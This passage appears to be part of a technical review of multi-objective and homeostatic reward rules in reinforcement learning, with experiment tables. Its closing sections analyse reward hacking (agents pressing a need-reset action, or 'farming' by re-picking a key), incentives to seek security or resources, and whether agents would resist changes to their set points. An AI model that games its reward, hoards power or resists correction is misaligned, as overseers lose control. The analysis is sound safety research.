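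Under either formula, the curiosity reward is typically around 7 per step, while most squares on these grids give no survival reward and the best gives 3 for each need. Al-Husaini and Rolf meant the rewards to be on a similar scale, but curiosity ended up well above the others. A weighted sum is very sensitive to this kind of mismatch, which is a weakness, but a designer would notice the problem after a single run and could try to fix it by lowering one weight.

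The same mismatch affects C-MORE differently. If the long-run value of curiosity is 7.3 or more, its weight in the C-MORE score is at most exp(−7.3), or about 0.0007, compared with 1 for a survival need that has just reached its constant of 5. Curiosity would then hardly influence the agent unless its value fell far. The agent might have found the distant resources through occasional random moves and the pull of their larger rewards. Al-Husaini and Rolf could have settled this by running C-MORE without a curiosity reward, but they report no such test.

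The linear results also vary more than they should. With equal weights, adding energy and physical integrity together first makes no difference to a weighted sum, so cases 1 and 2 should be the same task for the linear agent. Yet its curiosity total was negative on 22.96% of steps in the first case and 3.24% in the second. Either the weights differed or ten runs were too few for a stable figure. C-MORE's advantage in energy is too large for noise of this size to explain, but the individual percentages are not reliable to two decimal places.

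### Curiosity that can be satisfied

A designer could also keep the weighted sum but change the curiosity reward so that curiosity becomes a need the agent can satisfy. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (Metoyer, 2026) compared such a need with an ordinary novelty bonus. The agents learned with PPO in a small maze where they had to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. Unmet curiosity rose slightly at every step and fell by 0.1 whenever the agent saw a view new to that episode. The agent received its task reward plus the resulting reduction in drive, multiplied by a fixed coefficient.

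Metoyer trained 20 agents of each kind on the 8-by-8 maze and also tested them on a larger one. The table shows how many solved each maze.

| Curiosity reward | 8-by-8 maze | 16-by-16 maze |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary novelty bonus | 17 | 8 |
| Curiosity need, growing slowly | 11 | 6 |
| Curiosity need, growing four times as fast | 0 | 0 |

The ordinary bonus did better, although the difference between 8 and 6 could easily be due to chance. In another test, 11 of 20 agents solved the small maze with no curiosity reward, so the slow version of the need doesn't seem to have helped.

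The fast version may have failed partly because its curiosity rewards and penalties were too large relative to the task reward. Metoyer chose the coefficients so that the need and the ordinary bonus gave a randomly moving agent the same reward on average, which required a coefficient of about 7.4 for the fast version. Completely satisfying curiosity could then add 1.8 to the reward, and letting it build up to its maximum could subtract 5.5, while the task gave at most 1. The slow version, with a coefficient of about 1.2, is the fairer comparison.

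An agent with two further needs, for picking things up and opening doors, solved the small maze in all 20 runs. Those two needs also reward the agent for steps that the task requires, so this result alone does not strongly support homeostatic rewards. Metoyer therefore tested a version whose needs never grew back, so that relieving a need was in effect rewarded only once. Half of those agents had solved the maze by about 283,000 steps, compared with 312,000 for agents whose needs did grow back. The difference was not significant, and Metoyer had predicted the opposite, that returning needs would speed up learning. The advantage seems to have come from the hand-made rewards for picking up the key and opening the door.

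These experiments compare two kinds of bonus within a weighted sum, so they don't test C-MORE's way of combining objectives. They do show that setting a level at which curiosity is satisfied isn't enough to make an agent explore better.

### Continuous control

The tests so far used grids with a handful of actions. *Closing the Intent-to-Behavior Gap via Fulfillment Priority Logic* (2025) tests its rule on simulated machines instead. The designer first expresses each objective as a fulfilment between 0, complete failure, and 1, complete success. The learner multiplies its long-run values by 1 − γ to keep them on the same scale, then combines them with a power mean:

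combined fulfilment = [(x₁ᵖ + x₂ᵖ + … + xₙᵖ) / n]^(1/p)

The exponent p determines how much success on one objective can make up for failure on another. For fulfilments of 0.9 and 0.1, p = 1 gives the ordinary average, 0.5. As p approaches 0, the result approaches the geometric mean, 0.3. With p = −1 the result is 0.18, and as p falls further it approaches the minimum, 0.1. The logic's "and" operator uses p ≤ 0, so an agent that fails completely on one objective gets a combined score of zero. The experiments used p = 0 and p = −1.

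A high combined score also guarantees a minimum for each objective. With two objectives and p = −2, a combined score of 0.5 means that neither is below 0.38, whereas an ordinary average of 0.5 allows one to be at 0 if the other is at 1. The advantage almost disappears at high scores. A combined score of 0.9 guarantees at least 0.82 for each objective, and an ordinary average of 0.9 already guarantees 0.8. (The paper gives 0.38 instead of 0.82, which doesn't match its own formula.)

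The designer can also lower an objective's priority by adding an offset that makes it look better met than it is. An offset of 0.5 turns a fulfilment of 0 into 0.33. C-MORE does the reverse, using constants that make important needs look worse met. In the moon-landing task, fuel has an offset of 0.5, the landing itself and contact with the legs have 0.1, and getting near the pad has none. The agent therefore works first on approaching the pad and on fuel use later.

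A rule of this kind needs accurate value estimates, because an agent that overestimates how well it meets an objective will neglect that objective. The researchers modified DDPG, an established method for continuous actions, to penalize estimates that strayed from the returns the agent had received. In one test on Hopper, the simulated hopping robot, this cut the average error in the estimates from 0.627 to 0.146.

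The researchers compared their method with DDPG and three stronger learners, Soft Actor-Critic, TQC and CrossQ, on four standard tasks, running each learner with ten random seeds. They trained their own agent on fulfilments but scored every agent on the task's original reward, and counted the steps each needed to reach a set score.

| Task | New method | CrossQ | DDPG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moon landing, score of 200 | 20,000 | 36,000 | 128,000 |
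| Hopper, score of 2,000 | 27,400 | 66,600 | 154,400 |

The new method was also the fastest at swinging up a pendulum and at moving a robot arm to a target. The paper's main claim is up to 500% better sample efficiency than Soft Actor-Critic. Read literally, this means that Soft Actor-Critic needed six times as many steps on the task most favourable to the new method. The new method learned faster, but the researchers acknowledge that its final performance was lower. The lower final performance matters less for a real robot, where every step takes time and causes wear, than in a simulation that can run for as long as the designer likes.

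Scoring on the original reward favours the baselines, because they trained on it directly. The original rewards are also weighted sums whose coefficients the task designers had already tuned, which makes them a harder comparison than equal weights. However, the training signals differed in more than how they combined objectives. Hopper's original reward counts the robot's overall forward speed, while the new specification scores each limb's forward movement separately. The moon lander gets separate fulfilments for being near the pad and very near it. The new objectives might have sped up learning even if the agent had simply averaged them.

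An ablation in *Closing the Intent-to-Behavior Gap via Fulfillment Priority Logic* removes some of this doubt. After 48,000 steps on Hopper, the modified learner scored 2,289 with the logic and 750 without it. Many of the agents without it had learned to stand still and collect the bonus for staying upright, which comes to about 1,000. The learning algorithm was the same, so the difference must come from the training objective. But the comparison seems to change the individual objectives as well as the rule for combining them, so it can't separate their effects. A cleaner test would keep the same fulfilments and set p to 1, which turns the power mean into a weighted sum with equal weights.

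An agent that stands still in Hopper has failed to find the best policy, because Hopper's original reward is higher for moving forward, whereas an equally weighted agent that eats forever on the three tiles has found the best policy for its reward. The logic may therefore help on Hopper mainly by making good behaviour easier to discover.

The method still requires the designer to choose weights. In the pendulum task, the designer squares the fulfilment for staying upright, A, to emphasise it over the fulfilment for saving effort, B. Maximising the geometric mean of A² and B gives the same result as maximising 2 ln A + ln B, which is a sum of logarithms with weights of 2 and 1. The logarithms make a nearly failed objective far more urgent than it would be in a plain weighted sum.

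### Learning many utilities

A designer might also want one agent that can follow many preferences, some of them non-linear. Malerba and Mannion compared four families of scoring rules for such agents in *Evaluating Tunable Agents with Non-Linear Utility Functions under Expected Scalarised Returns* (2021). The task was to collect red, green and yellow items in an 8-by-8 grid within 30 steps, while a second agent took the red ones. Time spent and collisions with walls counted against the agent.

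Suppose each green item has a weight of 10. A linear rule gives 10 points for one item, 20 for two and 30 for three. A threshold rule with a threshold of two gives 0, 20 and 30. A capped rule, which Malerba and Mannion call a dual threshold, gives 10, 20 and 20, so two items fill the agent's need for green items. The fourth family uses a strict minimum, adjusted for scale. It sets a target for each objective, and the agent's score is the smallest share it has achieved of any target.

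Each network trained on rules drawn at random from a single family and received the current rule as an input. Malerba and Mannion trained six agents for every combination of family and network size, both with and without a record of past rewards, for a total of 192. Doubling every weight doubles the score even if the agent behaves the same way, so they could not compare average scores between families. Instead, they placed the agents in one fixed layout and measured how often an agent reached an outcome that was not dominated by any other outcome the agents found. These are the results for medium-sized networks without a record of past rewards.

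| Family | Episodes with an undominated outcome | Of these, the right outcome for the current rule |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 13.5% | 62.4% |
| Threshold | 10.8% | 56.8% |
| Capped | 30.6% | 38.7% |
| Target | 28.0% | 22.3% |

Agents with capped rules reached good compromises more than twice as often as linear agents, but often picked one that didn't suit the preference they had been given. Multiplying the two columns gives about 12% of episodes for capped rules and 8% for linear ones. With the largest networks, linear rules do better, at about 12% to 9%. The target agents' figures come from about a thousandth as many episodes, so they are weak evidence about the value of a strict minimum. The capped rules also had a built-in advantage, because an episode ended once nothing valuable remained. An agent that wanted only two green items could stop early and save time, which allowed outcomes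 that the linear rules did not encourage.

The non-linear agents were harder to train. Enlarging the network raised the linear agents' average score from 12.8 to 24.3 but lowered that of target agents without a record from 16.9 to 0.5. One comparison between families is valid, because linear rules are a special case of threshold and capped rules. When Malerba and Mannion tested the largest networks on linear rules, agents trained on linear rules scored 24.3, those trained on threshold rules 13.9 and those trained on capped rules 7.3. They suggest that more work on the training settings might have closed the gap.

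A record of past rewards made little difference, even though a non-linear rule generally requires one. It helped the smallest threshold agents but had mixed effects elsewhere. Malerba and Mannion think the agents may have inferred what they had collected by looking at the items still visible, since every episode began with the same number of each colour. An agent could not do this if its surroundings didn't show how hungry it was.

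### What tuning can fix

Changing the weights can remove some of the weighted sum's worst results. Smith and colleagues also tested an equally weighted sum on four tasks with bottles, doors and a box to push, in which the agent should reach its goal without causing damage. In the box task, the weighted sum scored −4 after training, while the best method scored 40. They then multiplied the objective for avoiding damage by 100, which for a weighted sum is the same as multiplying that objective's weight by 100. The weighted sum then scored 40 in the box task. It matched the best result in three of the four tasks and came within 0.1 of it in the fourth.

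In those tasks the best behaviour is a fixed plan, such as walking through a door and closing it behind you, and a suitable pair of weights makes that plan score highest. On the three tiles the agent has to alternate between needs, and no pair of weights favours that. An untuned weighted sum can fail in either kind of task, so its failure alone doesn't show that a non-linear rule was necessary. In the curiosity study, for example, the linear agent might have failed because of the weights, the form of the rule or both.

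Finding the right weights still takes work. Multiplying the damage objective by 10 instead of 100 left the score in the box task at −4. The paper on fulfilment logic cites a survey in which 92% of reinforcement learning experts said they designed rewards by trial and error. But designers of non-linear rules also have to choose constants, exponents, offsets and scales, and none of these studies reports putting equal effort into tuning the weights and the non-linear rules. A fairer test would use the same number of trial runs to tune each method, then score the agents on something none of them trained on directly, such as how long they survive.

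It would also include a weighted sum whose weights change with the agent's needs, like those of Calvo-Fullana and colleagues or Liu and colleagues. None of the tests of MORE, C-MORE, SFELLA or the fulfilment logic includes such a baseline.

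## Tests against ranked and thresholded needs

Rankings are designed to put one need before another, so when a task requires this, a ranking is a stronger baseline for testing the soft-minimum rules than an untuned weighted sum. Al-Husaini and Rolf concluded that MORE with priority constants beats a ranking. Smith and colleagues got a more mixed result for SFELLA, their exponential-and-logarithmic rule.

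### Urgent needs and cheap chances

In their 2021 study, Al-Husaini and Rolf wanted an agent that meets its urgent needs first but still serves the others when that takes little effort. They tested MORE with priority constants, the rule they later called C-MORE, against a weighted sum, a ranking and the options framework. An option is a course of action, such as going to the charger, defined by a rule for choosing actions, the states in which the agent may start it, and a condition for stopping. The agent picks an option much as it would pick a single action, and normally follows it until the stopping condition holds.

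Suppose a robot on its way to recharge could pick up a dropped tool, but doing so would lower its value for energy by 0.1. If the robot is following an option that runs until the battery is full, it will pass the tool by unless the designer has allowed for interruptions. It will also pass the tool by under a strict ranking with energy first, which allows no loss of energy for the sake of tidiness. With a tolerance of 0.1, the robot would stop for the tool, but it would do so even with an almost flat battery.

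Under C-MORE, the choice depends on how low the energy is. Suppose the constants are 2 for energy and 0 for tidiness, and the tool raises the tidiness value from 0 to 1, which adds 0.63 to the score. If the energy value is 1, the energy used on the detour lowers the score by 0.29, so the robot takes the detour. If the energy value is −1, it lowers the score by 2.11, so the robot drives on.

The abstract reports that only the modified MORE produced this opportunistic behaviour across a varied set of environments, but it gives no scores. Al-Husaini and Rolf accept that a designer can configure the other three methods to work optimally in any one environment, so their objection is to having to reconfigure them for each new one. The objection is fair, but C-MORE's constants may need resetting too. Their 2022 study of curiosity compared C-MORE only with a weighted sum, so it adds no evidence about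 rankings.

### Four tasks with a hidden penalty

Smith and colleagues published much more detail. They used four tasks from Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2021). That paper, *Potential-based multiobjective reinforcement learning approaches to low-impact agents for AI safety*, studies agents that should do their job without needless side effects. The agent receives one reward for the task and another for avoiding damage. The researchers score it on a third measure that it never receives, which is the task reward minus a penalty for any damage left at the end.

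- **Breakable bottles.** The agent carries two bottles along a row of five tiles. It can take both at once, but then it has a 10% chance of dropping one on each tile in between. Each delivery earns 25 points, each step costs 1, and each bottle left on the floor costs 50 in the hidden score.
- **Unbreakable bottles.** The rules are the same, except that the agent can pick up a bottle it has dropped.
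- **Doors.** The direct route to the goal takes six moves if the agent leaves the doors open and eight if it closes them. A detour without doors takes ten. The goal earns 50 points, and leaving a door open costs 10 in the hidden score.
- **Sokoban.** A box blocks the way to the goal, which again earns 50 points. The agent can quickly push the box into a corner, where it stays for good, or use a slower route that it can undo. The hidden penalty is 25 for each wall the box ends up touching.

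The thresholded ranking put damage first until it reached a set level, and then the task. Each agent learned for 5,000 episodes, making fewer random moves as it went, and then ran for another 100 episodes to measure what it had learned. Smith and colleagues repeated everything 100 times. These are the average hidden scores:

| Task | Stage | SFELLA | Thresholded ranking | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
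| Breakable bottles | During learning | 6.54 | 1.81 | 1.48 |
| | After learning | 36.00 | 36.00 | 27.42 |
| Unbreakable bottles | During learning | 27.99 | 27.09 | 28.76 |
| | After learning | 43.64 | 43.63 | 43.70 |
| Doors | During learning | 4.38 | 3.87 | −0.47 |
| | After learning | 43.00 | 43.00 | 25.00 |
| Sokoban | During learning | −10.29 | 10.76 | −14.97 |
| | After learning | 4.36 | 40.00 | −4.00 |

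In the breakable-bottles task, an agent that carries one bottle at a time needs 14 steps and scores 36. Carrying both takes six steps if the agent drops neither, but about 27% of the time it drops one and must fetch a replacement. With equal weights, carrying both is worth about 41.3 to the agent, because a broken bottle means losing only one point and making an extra trip. With the hidden penalty included, the actual average score is about 28, close to the weighted sum's 27.42.

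SFELLA turns the same values into about 3.44 for carrying both and 3.61 for carrying one at a time, so it narrowly picks the safe plan. In the doors task, the weighted sum trails by 18 points. Leaving two doors open would produce exactly this gap, since it loses 20 points and saves two moves.

SFELLA learned faster than the ranking on three of the four tasks, as the journal abstract reports, but on two of them the lead is less than one point. An earlier paper, *Improving performance in multi-objective decision-making in Bottles environments with soft maximin approaches* (Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas, 2021), claimed faster learning only for breakable bottles, where the lead is substantial. The journal abstract also reports the same optimal performance after learning, which is true of three tasks but clearly false of Sokoban.

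In Sokoban, a run scores −4 if the agent pushes the box into the corner and 40 if it takes the careful route. SFELLA's average of 4.36 is exactly what 19 careful runs and 81 careless ones would give. The ranking's average of 40 means the agent took the careful route every time.

The curve probably didn't cause this result. Pushing the box into the corner is worth about 46 on the task and −1 on damage, for a SFELLA score of 2.1. The careful route, if it leaves the box where it started, is worth about 40 and 0, for a score of 3.7. An agent with accurate values would therefore choose the careful route, but most of the SFELLA agents seem to have settled on the short route before they had learned what the longer one was worth. Smith and colleagues suggest that getting the damage right before pursuing the reward may be especially important in this task, and a ranking does this.

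They also tested ELA, which makes the same choices as MORE without priority constants. During learning it scored 4.08 with breakable bottles, 16.35 with unbreakable ones, −9.33 in the doors task and 5.28 in Sokoban. It beat the ranking only with breakable bottles. A likely reason is that the curve is so flat for large gains that task values of 20 and 44 both add almost exactly 1 to the score, so the agent has hardly any reason to finish quickly. Al-Husaini and Rolf's good results for MORE therefore don't carry over to these tasks, at least without the constants.

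### The agent that stands still

Agents using the ranking learned slowly with breakable bottles because some stopped pursuing the task. In some repetitions, their task reward levelled off at about episode 2,000 and didn't catch up with SFELLA's until about episode 4,000.

The agent gets stuck when a random action makes it pick up a second bottle. It can't put one down, because its only actions are to move left, move right and pick up a bottle, according to the documentation for the Farama Foundation's *Breakable Bottles*, a public version of the task. If the agent leaves the source, it may drop a bottle, and this risk is evidently more than the threshold allows, whereas nothing can break if it stays. Avoiding damage ranks first, so the agent stays and loses a point at every step.

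The stall ends as the agent makes fewer random moves and stops picking up second bottles. But it has only learned to avoid holding two bottles, and a trained agent given a second one would presumably stall again. A SFELLA agent with two bottles would keep walking, because crossing with both scores about 3.5 and standing still scores less the longer it lasts.

Whether this is a fault depends on what the top objective stands for. Smith and colleagues concede that the ranking's behaviour is probably optimal if damage is a matter of safety and the task is optional. A robot that can't move without risking harm arguably should stop and wait for help. But an agent with bodily needs can't wait safely, because its battery keeps running down.

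Others have reported the same problem. Vamplew, Foale and colleagues had already seen thresholded agents stop taking useful actions during learning. *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (Tercan and Prabhu, 2024) lists failure to reach the goal among the practical problems of earlier thresholded methods. It proposes several fixes, as well as LPA, the projection method that Qiu and colleagues later used as a baseline.

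### Small errors at the threshold

A threshold also magnifies small mistakes in the agent's value estimates. Q-learning tends to overestimate values because it always builds on the highest-rated next action, whose rating is often partly luck. Vamplew, Watkins and colleagues measured how much this matters, using the ten best routes in a version of the submarine task Deep Sea Treasure. They added the same error to the treasure and time estimates of every route, then checked which route each rule picked. They repeated this 1,000 times for each rule, with different weights or thresholds each time.

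The weighted sum never changed its choice, because adding the same amount to every option does not change their order. The thresholded ranking often chose wrongly even with the smallest errors, and almost always did with the largest. In one example, the agent must finish within 13 steps and, subject to that limit, collect as much treasure as possible. A route worth 18.5 in treasure takes 14 steps, so it should fail, but an error of 2.5 reduces its estimated length to 11.5 steps and moves it from eighth place to first.

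When the errors differed from route to route, the weighted sum also made mistakes, but they were fewer and less serious than the ranking's. The researchers set the errors by hand, so the test shows how sensitive each rule is to them but not how often a learning agent would make them.

The tests didn't include a soft minimum such as MORE, but its response to the uniform error can be derived. Adding an amount δ to every value multiplies every action's MORE score by exp(−δ). The order of the actions stays the same, so MORE is as robust to this error as a weighted sum. SFELLA lacks this property because its curve changes shape at zero.

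### Making the curve coarser

Smith and colleagues thought SFELLA learned faster with breakable bottles because it responds to every small change in either objective, whereas under a ranking the task doesn't count until damage reaches the threshold. To test this, they made SFELLA less sensitive by rounding the values of one objective to the nearest multiple of a step size before applying the curve. They expected the agent to do worse as the steps grew. The table shows average scores during learning. In Sokoban, they also rescaled SFELLA's rewards.

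| Task | Damage, steps of 0.01 | Damage, steps of 1 | Damage, steps of 100 | Task reward, steps of 0.01 | Task reward, steps of 1 | Task reward, steps of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakable bottles | 6.61 | 4.08 | 1.39 | 6.47 | 6.37 | −40.38 |
| Unbreakable bottles | 27.94 | 28.77 | 28.72 | 27.91 | 27.79 | −8.23 |
| Doors | 4.02 | 4.64 | −1.02 | 3.96 | 3.80 | −39.01 |
| Sokoban | −18.01 | −18.60 | −48.86 | −17.91 | −20.83 | −23.52 |

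The biggest falls in score come from rounding rewards to steps of 100. Completing any of the tasks is worth less than 50, which rounds to zero, so the agent can't tell success from doing nothing and would be expected to fail. Smith and colleagues took the falling scores as confirmation, but steps this large remove the reward for success rather than imitate a threshold.

The middle column for damage is more informative but points to a different failure. Carrying two bottles has an expected damage of about 0.27, which rounds to zero in steps of 1. The coarser agent therefore ignores the risk and acts recklessly, whereas the ranked agent stalls because it is too careful. With steps of 100, SFELLA scores 1.39, almost the same as the weighted sum's 1.44, which also suggests recklessness. Steps of 1 slightly improved the score in the doors and unbreakable-bottles tasks.

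Smith and colleagues also acknowledge that the ranking's threshold was tuned to these tasks, while the steps in their coarser SFELLA always started from zero. They suspect that tuning the steps' position would have helped. A more direct test would leave SFELLA unchanged, soften the ranking's threshold, and count how often the agent gets stuck with two bottles. The Sokoban results add nothing to the argument, since SFELLA scored about −18 there even with the finest steps, worse than the −10.29 it scored before the rescaling that was meant to help it.

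### Larger and smaller rewards

Smith and colleagues also predicted that SFELLA would have its greatest advantage over the ranking when the size of the rewards changed, because SFELLA has no threshold to retune. They multiplied either the task reward or the damage reward by 0.01, 0.1, 10 or 100, giving 32 new conditions across the four tasks. During learning, SFELLA was significantly better than the ranking in 16 of them and significantly worse in 7. They concluded that they had been wrong to expect its greatest advantage under changes of scale.

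The effect on performance after learning depended on which reward changed. Making the task reward a hundred times larger or smaller had no effect on the ranking in three tasks, where it still scored 36, 43 and 40, and almost none with unbreakable bottles. A ranking is meant to prevent the lower reward from outweighing damage, however large that reward becomes. SFELLA lacked this protection in Sokoban, where making the task reward ten times larger reduced its average score to 3.04, which corresponds to 16 careful runs out of 100.

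Shrinking the damage reward to a tenth made the ranking fail instead, because the same damage now passed the threshold. The agent took the careless route in both Sokoban and the doors task, and its score with breakable bottles dropped to 27.58, about what carrying two at a time would earn. SFELLA still closed the doors but failed in the other two tasks, scoring only 16.02 with breakable bottles. With the damage reward a hundred times larger, both rules made the agent too cautious with unbreakable bottles. The ranking scored 37.80 and SFELLA 39.37, compared with 43.62 for the weighted sum.

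The most awkward result for both non-linear rules is how quickly the weighted sum learned with the damage reward multiplied by 100. It had the highest score during learning in all four tasks. It also compares well with the other two rules at the original scale, where the ranking's threshold was in tune:

| Task | Weighted sum, damage × 100 | SFELLA, original rewards | Thresholded ranking, original rewards |
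|---|---|---|---|
| Breakable bottles | 6.05 | 6.54 | 1.81 |
| Unbreakable bottles | 27.42 | 27.99 | 27.09 |
| Doors | 3.95 | 4.38 | 3.87 |
| Sokoban | 10.86 | −10.29 | 10.76 |

A single weight of 100 therefore beat the ranking on all four tasks, though only narrowly on three. It scored within 0.6 points of SFELLA on three tasks and 21 points higher on the fourth. Choosing this weight required seeing the results first, but a designer facing a new task wouldn't know the right threshold in advance either.

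### Comparisons nobody has run

The baseline in this study was fair. The tasks came from the group that had developed the thresholded method for them, and Vamplew gave Smith and colleagues code and advice. The choice of SFELLA is a bigger concern. Smith and colleagues started with four new rules and concentrated on the one that did best on these same tasks, so its lead probably somewhat overstates its advantage. The 100 repetitions don't remove this bias, because they vary the agent's random moves but not the layout of the grid. Even a statistically solid lead of half a point could therefore disappear on a different layout.

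Smith and colleagues tested the ranking only on tasks where one objective, zero damage, can be fully achieved, which is the situation that suits it best. They did not test it in the food-and-drink experiments, where neither need stays met.

Their ranking method was also older and had no convergence guarantee. The learners in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* have convergence proofs, but no one has compared them, or the projection methods of Tercan and Prabhu and of Qiu and colleagues, with MORE, C-MORE or SFELLA on the same tasks. Breakable bottles would be a good place to start, because SFELLA has its clearest advantage there, and a newer ranked method that never stalled would remove it. The Farama Foundation version of the task is public, so the experiment would be easy to run.

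## Does a need that can be filled keep an agent within bounds?

Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas tested their rules on bottles and doors because they wanted agents that do a job without causing damage. Pihlakas has since made a broader argument in *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment* (2025), that an agent has less reason to go to extremes if it has several needs and each has a level that counts as enough. An agent with a target of 100 paperclips makes them and then rests, while an agent rewarded for every paperclip never stops. Beren Millidge makes a similar case in *Hedonic Loops and Taming RL*, noting that animals usually want enough food rather than as much as possible.

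The argument that a fillable need keeps an agent within bounds combines three claims: a flaw in the agent's measure of success will cause less harm, the agent will seek fewer resources, and people will find its goals easier to change.

### When the measure is wrong

According to Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. A set point limits how far the agent pushes the measure. A heating system with a set point of 20 degrees and a thermometer that reads two degrees too low will hold the room at 22 degrees, which is tolerable. A system rewarded for every extra degree would keep heating even with a perfect thermometer.

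The protection fails if the measure stops responding. With a thermometer stuck at 15, the system with a set point also heats without limit. A set point that is out of reach causes similar trouble, because a squared penalty can grow without limit. Suppose one need is stuck about 10 units short. Moving it one unit closer reduces the penalty by 100 − 81 = 19, so the agent would let another need fall more than 4 units below its set point to achieve this. Pihlakas says that the agent must sometimes abandon such a goal, but gives no rule for when.

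A squared penalty also depends on how the designer divides up a harm. Harming one person by 10 units gives a penalty of 100, while harming ten people by one unit each gives a total penalty of only 10. Pihlakas warns that splitting a large discrepancy into many small ones can hide it.

### Wanting enough, and wanting to be sure of it

Millidge argues that a bounded goal gives an agent much less incentive to seek power, provided the goal is fairly easy to achieve. But an agent that has reached its goal can still gain by guarding against losses, and some bounded goals strengthen that incentive. Suppose an agent has a target of 100 paperclips and its penalty is the square of the shortfall. It gains nothing by making more than 100, but losing them all would bring a penalty of 10,000. Once it has 100, cutting the risk of such a theft from 1% to 0.1% reduces the expected penalty from 100 to 10,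 a gain of 90, whereas making the last nine paperclips gained it only 81. For an agent that gets one point per paperclip, the same cut in risk is worth 0.9 and the nine paperclips are worth 9.

The gain from security does shrink, since each further tenfold cut in the risk is worth a tenth as much as the one before, so even a small penalty on effort would eventually stop the agent. The objection is strongest when adding security takes little effort, for example if the agent can build a helper that guards the paperclips and has no level of security at which it stops. Defenders reply that the helper's side effects would disturb the agent's other needs, but this reply holds only if those needs cover whatever the helper damages.

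When a need keeps running down, a set point limits how much an agent stores at once but not how much future supply it may try to secure. A robot that uses one unit of charge a day may never aim to hold more than 10 units in its battery, but over ten years it needs about 3,650. Steeply discounting future rewards would weaken the incentive to hoard, but it would also stop the robot from preparing for real shortages. Pihlakas accepts that money and guarantees against future risks can remain unbounded goals, and proposes giving them diminishing returns.

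### Moving the set point

Pihlakas argues that a homeostatic agent should be easy to correct, because it expects its set points to change and has no strong reason to prevent this once its needs are met. Whether this holds depends on how the designer counts a change of set point in the agent's reward. Suppose an agent's stock and set point are both 10, and people raise the set point to 20. If drive is the squared deviation from the set point, it jumps from 0 to 100. If the reward counts this jump as a loss, the agent has a reason to resist the change. If the reward ignores the jump, the agent gains 100 by raising its stock to 20, so it has a reason to encourage people to keep moving the set point. Pihlakas says that the agent should neither resist changes nor cause them, and that the details still need to be worked out.

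Millidge discusses whether a trained agent can change its behaviour quickly when its goals change. Animals can do this, and Millidge cites work by Morrison and Berridge in which animals short of salt for the first time sought out salty water they had previously disliked. An artificial agent could imitate this by learning a separate value for each reward, as MORE agents do, and changing only how it combines those values, although large changes may still require new learning.

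A control of this kind makes an agent adjustable without making it willing to be adjusted. Millidge also notes that people sometimes cheat their own regulatory systems, and that many would probably remove them if they could feel pleasure without building tolerance.

### An agent that can reset its needs

In a November 2026 study, Metoyer tested whether artificial agents would cheat in this way by giving them an action that reset their needs directly. Changing one's own reward signal like this is called wireheading. The study also compared a curiosity need with a novelty bonus.

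The study used two tasks from MiniGrid, a set of simple grid worlds. DoorKey is the 8-by-8 maze from the curiosity tests, with a limit of 640 steps. In KeyCorridor, the agent must pick up a key, unlock a door and pick up a ball within 270 steps. Solving either task earns up to 1 point, and slower solutions earn less.

The agent had three needs: to explore, to grasp and to open. Each started every episode at 0.5 and grew at every step, up to 1. A new view lowered the need to explore by 0.1, picking up the key removed the need to grasp, and unlocking the door removed the need to open. The drive was the sum of the squared needs, so it started at 3 × 0.5² = 0.75, and the agent earned a reward for reducing it. Metoyer changed MiniGrid's seventh action, which otherwise does nothing in these tasks, to set all three needs to zero.

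However often an agent presses this reset, its rewards for reducing the drive add up to at most the starting drive, so an episode without a solution yields no more than 0.75. Metoyer checked 200 layouts of each task and found a solution with a total reward above 0.75 on every one. When the reset was available, in the best solutions the agent pressed it once or twice and then completed the task, for a total of at least 1.46.

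The agents learned with PPO for two million steps. Some runs used advantage normalisation, which rescales PPO's estimates of how much better each action was than expected to have a similar spread in every batch. The table shows how many of 20 agents solved each task.

| Task and growth of needs | Normalisation | Task reward only | Needs, no reset | Needs with reset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey, 1/160 per step | On | 11 | 20 | 1 |
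| DoorKey, 1/160 per step | Off | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| DoorKey, 1/40 per step | On | 11 | 11 | 1 |
| DoorKey, 1/40 per step | Off | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| KeyCorridor, 1/160 per step | On | 20 | 20 | 0 |

(The agents with only the task reward had no needs, so their DoorKey figures appear twice.)

With the reset, 78 of the 80 DoorKey agents failed to solve the maze, although they kept their needs well satisfied. When Metoyer replayed the trained agents, their average drive was between 0.018 and 0.043, and they collected 93–96% of the maximum reward for reducing it. They picked up the key, the first step of the task, in 73–92% of episodes, but opened the door in only 14–17%.

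However, these agents chose almost at random rather than favoring the reset consistently. An agent choosing evenly among seven actions would press the reset on about 14% of steps. The trained agents pressed it on 6–10% of steps when needs grew slowly and 19–27% when needs grew fast. All but one of the 80 agents reached the goal at least once, but most never learned to repeat it. Metoyer concludes that PPO failed to learn the task, which is more accurate than saying it learned to wirehead.

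Metoyer suggests, without having tested it, that pressing the reset at random already keeps the needs low and that the frequent small rewards obscure the rare reward for reaching the goal. The reset also removes most of the reward that the needs gave for picking up the key. Picking it up normally earns about 0.25 for relieving a grasping need of 0.5, but only about 0.002 if the agent pressed the reset seven steps earlier and needs grow slowly. This would explain why the agents lost the benefit of having needs, but not why they did worse than agents with no needs.

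### What helped

Charging for each press was the most successful remedy. Metoyer tried it in DoorKey with slow growth and normalisation on.

| Cost per press | Agents that solved the maze | Steps on which the typical agent pressed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 of 20 | 6.1% |
| 0.01 | 3 of 20 | 4.3% |
| 0.1 | 20 of 20 | 1.0% |
| 1 | 20 of 20 | 0.0% |

A random agent presses the reset about 91 times in a full episode. With a penalty of 0.1 per press, it would lose about 9 points, far more than it could gain from its needs and the task together. Metoyer had expected only 3 of 20 agents to solve the maze with this penalty. The 20 agents learned more slowly than agents without a reset, and 7 of them still pressed it at least once per episode.

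The remedy works in a maze because the program can count every press. A designer who could detect every way a real robot might interfere with its own gauges could probably block that interference instead. Turning off normalisation didn't prevent the failure.

Agents without the reset sometimes failed in another way, repeatedly dropping the key and picking it up again to relieve the need to grasp. Metoyer calls this farming. In DoorKey with normalisation on, no agents farmed when needs grew by 1/160 per step, but 9 of 20 did at 1/40 and 18 of 20 did at 1/30. Farming was a poor strategy even for satisfying the agents' needs. At 1/20, the fastest rate, the farming agents' needs to explore and open stayed near their maximum, and their total reward from the needs was negative.

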